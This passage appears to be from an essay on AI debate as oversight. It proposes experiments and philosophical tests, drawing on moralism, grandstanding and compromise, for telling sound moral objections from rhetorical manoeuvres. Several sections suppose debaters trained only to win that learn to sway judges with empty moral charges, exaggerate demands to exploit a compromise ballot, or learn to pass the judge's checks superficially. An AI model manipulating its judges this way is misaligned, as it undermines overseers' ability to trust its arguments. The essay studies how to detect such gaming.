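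One debater would then argue its case in either practical or moral terms, using the same facts at the same length. Only the moral speech would call the other option morally wrong and treat its supporters as complicit. The opponent would give the same practical speech each time. Independent readers would check that both versions of the first debater's speech made the same number of factual claims, because a more informative speech might win for that reason alone. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* provides messages that researchers could adapt, though they would have to give both versions the same reasons.

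The researchers would also vary the ballot. Half the judges would choose between the two debaters' options, and the other half could also choose a compromise. The researchers would randomly assign judges to the four resulting groups and instruct all of them to compare the expected consequences of the options.

The judges who heard only the practical case are the baseline. If 50% of them choose to keep the buses and 60% of those who heard the moral speech do, the moral framing has raised support by ten percentage points. On the longer ballot, the researchers would compare how many judges in each group chose the compromise. That number could go up or down, depending on whether judges adopt a rule that the compromise breaks.

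The experiment would need about 385 verdicts for each frame on each ballot to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%, and about 1,560 to have the same chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. These figures assume that each verdict comes from a different judge. If Rahman and colleagues had split their 448 debates between two frames on a single ballot, they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 13 points or more. The persuasion experiments show that researchers can recruit enough people to detect smaller effects.

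Experiments with AI judges would also need a control in which the practical speech is reworded but not moralized. If rewording the speech changes eight verdicts in a hundred and moralizing it changes nine, the moral frame has had almost no effect. Two existing studies use designs that could help. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) presented 27 versions of the trolley problem, a choice about whether to sacrifice one person to save others, under ten ethical perspectives, including a default with no explicit moral framing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate an argument's legal content from its rhetorical form when a model acts as a judge in court, and also varies which side speaks first. A debate experiment should also vary the order and have each side moralize in half of the debates, so that an advantage for moral speech can't come from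 speaking last or having the better case.

After the verdict, the judges would rate the benefits of each option, how far they trusted each debater's figures and how much they saw the question as a moral one. If their trust in the opponent's figures had fallen but their moral conviction had not changed, the speech probably worked by discrediting the opponent. The judges must answer these questions after the verdict because Luttrell's experiments suggest that thinking of a view as moral may itself harden it.

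A shift in verdicts could also be justified if the moral speech drew attention to a real wrong. The researchers could test for this by adding a relevant fact to some disputes, for example that blind passengers cannot use the cheaper ticket machine. If judges respond to reasons, their verdicts should shift a lot when the moral speech contains such a fact and very little when it only restates a known drawback in harsher words. If the verdicts shift equally in both cases, the judges are responding to the wording.

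Fixed speeches would show whether moralizing works on judges, but not whether debaters would learn to do it. To test that, developers could train debaters on the same disputes, rewarding them only for winning, and count their moral charges before and after training. They would also need to train a second group with judges who had proved hard to sway. If moral charges became common only in front of the judges who rewarded them, the cause would be the judging rather than training in general.

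## How can a judge tell a sound moral objection from a manoeuvre?

A judge who ignored every moral argument to protect herself from moralizing would decide some disputes badly, because people sometimes bargain over costs and votes when one side correctly objects that the whole arrangement is immoral.

### Disputes that were moral all along

The delegates who drew up the US Constitution in 1787 treated slavery largely as something to bargain over. They counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808, and required states to hand over people who escaped. In his lectures *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006), the philosopher Avishai Margalit quotes the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who called this agreement between North and South "a covenant with death" and refused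 to retreat "a single inch".

A judge who discounted moral arguments would have marked Garrison down for rejecting every middle option and treating his opponents as wrongdoers, and so would have favoured the slaveholders. *The Cost of Compromise and the Covenant with Death* (2011) uses these bargains, along with the Compromise of 1850, to rebut writers who argue that compromise made America and must therefore be good for it.

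Comparing consequences could also have condemned slavery, if the person comparing them had counted the suffering of enslaved people as fully as their owners' profits. But the two sides disagreed about whether to count it that way, and economic data could not settle that disagreement. Even a pragmatic judge makes a moral judgement about whose losses count before she compares consequences.

Hiring software can raise the same problem today. Suppose a company finds that a program sorts applications faster and more cheaply than its staff, but rejects qualified people over fifty more often than equally qualified younger ones. A debater who calls this unfair has pointed out a loss to the rejected applicants that does not appear in the company's accounts. The moral message about hiring that Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested made a similar objection, but we can't judge from its effect on readers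 whether the objection was correct.

The political scientist Kristen Garrett, writing for Christian readers, accepts the evidence that moral conviction makes people more hostile and less willing to compromise, but she also credits moral conviction with helping to abolish slavery and win women the vote. If she is right, a judge needs a way to assess each moral argument separately.

### Moralism and grandstanding

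Philosophers have tried to say when moral criticism is out of place, for example in *What's wrong with moralism* (2006), a collection edited by Tony Coady. Julia Driver's *Moralism* (2005) defines moralism as the illicit use of moral considerations. People can be moralistic by treating a moral rule as absolute, demanding more than morality requires, or presenting a consideration as moral when it isn't. In the night-bus dispute, a debater would be treating a rule as absolute if it claimed that a city may never withdraw a bus, and demanding too much if it claimed that the council must run one past every door.

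A judge can't call an objection to cutting the lines "illicit" until she has decided whether cutting them is wrong, which is what the debaters disagree about. Craig Taylor's account instead places the fault in how the critic treats the other person. Vaccarezza and Zuolo (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explain that for Taylor a moralistic person lacks a certain responsiveness to others but need not be mistaken about the moral facts. On that view, a moralistic debater could still be right about whether cutting the lines is wrong.

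A judge who considers only consequences can also be accused of moralism. Driver notes that some critics regard consequentialism, the theory that the best action is the one with the best results, as moralistic, although she defends it against one version of that charge.

Judges still have a good reason to reject weak moral objections. According to *The problem with moralism*, unwarranted moral criticism reduces the force of legitimate criticism. If judges reward every debater who speaks of betrayal, the accusation will be less persuasive when a debater has found a real betrayal.

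Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, make a similar complaint about people who use moral talk to convince others that they are morally respectable. Such people try to outdo one another's claims, display more outrage than the case deserves, or "trump up" moral problems. Tosi and Warmke argue that this makes listeners cynical and less able to recognise when outrage is a reliable sign of injustice. They concede that grandstanding can do good, such as by building pressure for a reform the public would otherwise have overlooked.

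Grandstanders also tend to call their views self-evident and refuse to discuss them. Tosi and Warmke grant that experience may give some people moral insight that others lack. For example, some members of the military said they understood better than civilians why the United States was right to exchange five Taliban detainees for one captured soldier. But Tosi and Warmke object when speakers who still have arguments to offer use such insight to end a discussion.

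Trumping up has the same weakness as the definition of moralism. A review of Tosi and Warmke's later book, *Grandstanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes trumping up as moralizing "a previously non-moral issue". If that means an issue people had not yet treated as moral, the first person to object to any accepted cruelty would be guilty of it. The 2016 definition avoids this by covering only cases where no moral problem exists, but a judge must then decide whether one exists before she can use the label.

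In *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* (2023), Flowerree and Satta doubt that listeners can identify grandstanders, because grandstanding depends on a hidden motive and a grandstander tries to sound sincere. People also judge their political opponents uncharitably and often don't know what those opponents have read or done. Flowerree and Satta therefore recommend answering the reasons a speaker gives and criticizing only conduct that everyone can see, such as interrupting. If someone says that a government can't afford a basic income, explaining how to pay for it is more useful than replying "You must not care about the poor," which doesn't help anyone decide on the policy.

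Tosi and Warmke partly agree. In a shorter essay, *Moral grandstanding* (2017), they warn readers not to use their argument to attack people who say things they dislike.

All these philosophers write about people. Looking for motives seems even less useful in an AI debate, because developers may have trained both debaters to win. A debater with a sound moral objection and one with an empty accusation would have the same incentive to speak.

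### Compromises that nobody should make

Gutmann and Thompson (2010) describe an uncompromising mindset in which politicians stand on principle and mistrust their opponents' motives. They argue that this mindset suits election campaigns, but that it favours the status quo when politicians keep it while governing, because it prevents improvements.

Gutmann and Thompson argue that hardly any important interest comes without a principle attached, in reply to the common view that politicians should compromise on their interests but never on their principles. The cost of health care is an interest, for example, but it affects whether people can meet their basic needs. And if covering everyone is a principle, refusing to compromise on principles would rule out a law that covers many more people but not all of them.

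They prefer the example of the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Democrats wanted to close loopholes for the wealthy and accepted a cut in the top tax rate from 50% to 28%. Republicans wanted lower rates and gave up $30 billion a year in deductions. Neither side got a law that matched its principles, but both thought the new law was better than the existing one.

Margalit accepts most compromises but calls some "rotten". A rotten compromise establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, and by humiliation he means treating people as though they weren't human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement. He allows that the framers of the Constitution might have a defence if they believed in good faith that the union would help end slavery. But slavery would have to end within about a generation, because he thinks it wrong to sacrifice people's whole lives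 for their descendants.

James Madison, one of the Constitution's framers, disliked its clause protecting the slave trade for twenty years, but he defended it because the previous arrangement had allowed the trade to continue forever. His argument is close to Gutmann and Thompson's view that a compromise must at least improve on the status quo. Levinson's *Compromise and Constitutionalism* instead applies Margalit's standard and judges the Constitution's protection of slavery to be a rotten compromise.

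Gutmann and Thompson object that Margalit's limit of one generation is arbitrary, because a compromise that lasts longer might prevent even more cruelty. They add that a fixed limit can make everything it permits look acceptable, and that nobody knows in advance what a negotiation will make possible. Margalit concedes that it is an overstatement to say rotten compromises must be avoided "come what may", because it is permissible to accept one to prevent much worse cruelty.

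In *Cockroaches and Compromise*, a review of later books by all three, Paul Starr agrees that the limit is partly arbitrary. But he thinks a statesman should tremble before signing an agreement that lets an inhumane regime continue, and he finds no such sense of the forbidden in Gutmann and Thompson. He also warns that a long series of compromises can end badly. He considers the 1986 tax law a key step towards greater inequality.

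Starr's point is persuasive for slavery, but running fewer buses is nowhere near systematic cruelty and humiliation. A debater who calls the mixed plan unthinkable is using language that belongs to much graver cases. Margalit describes how negotiators use such language as a tactic, declaring their land holy to commit themselves to a demand and pressure the other side to give way. He considers this dangerous because they may find the commitment very hard to withdraw.

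### Five questions for the debaters

Based on these arguments, a judge could ask five questions of an AI debater who makes a moral objection. The arguments come from work on public argument and politics, so applying them to AI debates is an inference.

One test is whether the debater can state its principle without mentioning the opponent. "A city should not take away the only way that low-paid workers can get to their jobs" passes, and so does "An employer should not reject people because of their age." "Only someone heartless would propose this" fails. An objection to a particular party can still rest on a general principle. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, was rotten because of who signed it, and that a decent German government could have made an arguable case for the same territory. His principle is that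 nobody should make a pact with a regime that sets out to destroy morality itself.

A judge can ask whether the principle also condemns the debater's own proposal. Gutmann and Thompson complain that people hold compromises to moral standards that they don't apply to the status quo. If a city must never leave people waiting in the cold to save money, the present timetable is also wrong, because it leaves crowds waiting in the centre. The debater who wants to keep it would need a narrower principle, perhaps about people who have no other way to travel. Likewise, a debater who wants the company to go back to human recruiters would have to show that recruiters discriminate less than the software. *On moralism* (2005) traces this consistency to a broad duty to think generously of others and sternly of ourselves. But inconsistency doesn't make an objection false, since a slaveholder who said that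 slavery was wrong would have been right despite his hypocrisy.

A judge can ask whether the wrong comes in degrees. A debater can consistently claim that stranding any passenger is wrong and that stranding them on four nights is less bad than on seven. If it claims that both are equally bad, it should have to explain why, because that claim removes the compromise in the numerical example of the three timetables. A version of the hiring software that rejects fewer older applicants would be an improvement, although it would still wrong the people it rejects unfairly. Even opponents of slavery could reason this way. Garrett describes how the British politician William Wilberforce worked for partial prohibitions when full emancipation was impossible, without giving up his aim.

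A judge can test a moral objection by asking whether it would survive a change in the facts. Cardiff University's *Moralism wins, morality loses* describes one form of moralism as insisting that people stick to a principle even when the facts call for adjusting it. The judge could ask the debater who wants to keep the lines open whether closing them would still be wrong if a free shuttle took every night worker to the door. If the debater says yes, its concern can't be that workers would be stranded, and it should say what else is wrong. She could ask the critic of the software whether the objection would remain if an audit found that age made no difference to the results. Some sound objections survive most changes of fact. Slavery would still be wrong if every owner provided good food and housing, but an abolitionist could explain that it was wrong because the enslaved person was not free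 to leave.

A judge can ask whether the charge is about the act or the opponent's motives. The other debater can check a claim about the act, such as "This plan leaves hospital cleaners without a way home." If the charge is about motives, such as "You don't care about cleaners," Flowerree and Satta's argument gives the judge good reason to set it aside. A motive can still matter when it is part of the wrong, as it would be if the company had bought the software to avoid hiring older people. The debater should then have to produce evidence of that purpose, such as a memo, and not infer it from the company's wish to save money.

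An objection can pass all five tests and still be mistaken. If judges relied on the tests, developers would also end up training debaters to pass them, and a debater could easily learn to leave out its opponent's name and avoid mentioning motives. The questions about degrees, facts and the debater's own proposal are harder to evade because the answers commit it to a position. If it says that a shuttle would remove its objection, for example, the other side can propose one.

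A debater with a sound objection may also answer badly. After a poor answer, the judge should question the debater further, or let its opponent respond, before she dismisses the objection.

### Changing the form of the verdict

The people who run a debate could also give the judge a compromise option, so that she can choose the mixed bus plan when she thinks both sides have a point. People seem to use such options in moral dilemmas, and the experiment outlined earlier, with a short and a long ballot, would test whether debate judges use them too.

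If the moral objection is sound, however, a middle option can make part of a serious wrong look reasonable. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted one slave state and one free state and drew a line across the map. The deal balanced the demands of the politicians but was unfair to the people on either side of the line who remained enslaved.

Debaters could also exploit the option by exaggerating their demands. Winston Churchill described Munich as a robbery in which the gunman demands one pound, then two, and finally settles for one pound, seventeen shillings and sixpence, which is nearly the full two pounds. A judge who looks for the midpoint between two demands rewards this exaggeration. She would be safer comparing the compromise with what would happen without it, and asking whom it would harm. Kirshner (2018) warns against treating political compromises like those between spouses, who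 supposedly care about everyone their agreement affects. Two debaters who want to win have no such concern for the night passengers or the rejected applicants.

The judge could also score consequences and moral constraints separately. She would first estimate each timetable's effects, then name any moral rule it breaks and say how serious the breach is. Readers of the verdict could then see whether a moral charge had lowered her estimate of the benefits without new evidence, or whether she had counted the same harm twice.

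But someone has to decide how to combine the two scores. If an option lost 30 points for breaking the rule against age discrimination, discriminatory software would still win if it scored 31 points better on costs, so a large enough saving would outweigh the discrimination. If any broken rule vetoed an option instead, a debater would only need to persuade the judge that a rule applied, and moralizing would be more effective than before. Gutmann and Thompson's argument about interests and principles also suggests that the two lists would overlap. For example, a cleaner's lost job is a consequence, and it may also be why cutting the line is wrong.

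The evidence that people can score this way is indirect. Participants in Bauman and Skitka's charity experiment could judge a procedure separately from its outcome, but neither judgement was a forecast of consequences.

Third, the judge could rule on an accusation before she weighs the rest of the case. If the keep debater says that its opponent hid the effect on hospital staff, the judge can look for it in the opening statement. If she finds it there, she can tell both sides that the accusation was false and decide the case without it. Kennedy and Schweitzer's results give some reason to think this would help, because participants trusted an accuser less after they saw that the proposals were harmless. But Luttrell's experiments suggest that thinking of a view as moral can harden it, so starting with the accusation might make the judge less open to the evidence that follows.

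This procedure works only for accusations about how a debater has behaved. The judge can't decide whether closing the line would abandon people until she knows who rides it and how else they could travel. If she ruled on that charge at the start, she might throw out a sound objection before hearing the facts that support it. She would risk the same mistake with the applicants over fifty if she dismissed "this software is unfair" as an attack on the company before anyone had shown her whom the software rejects.
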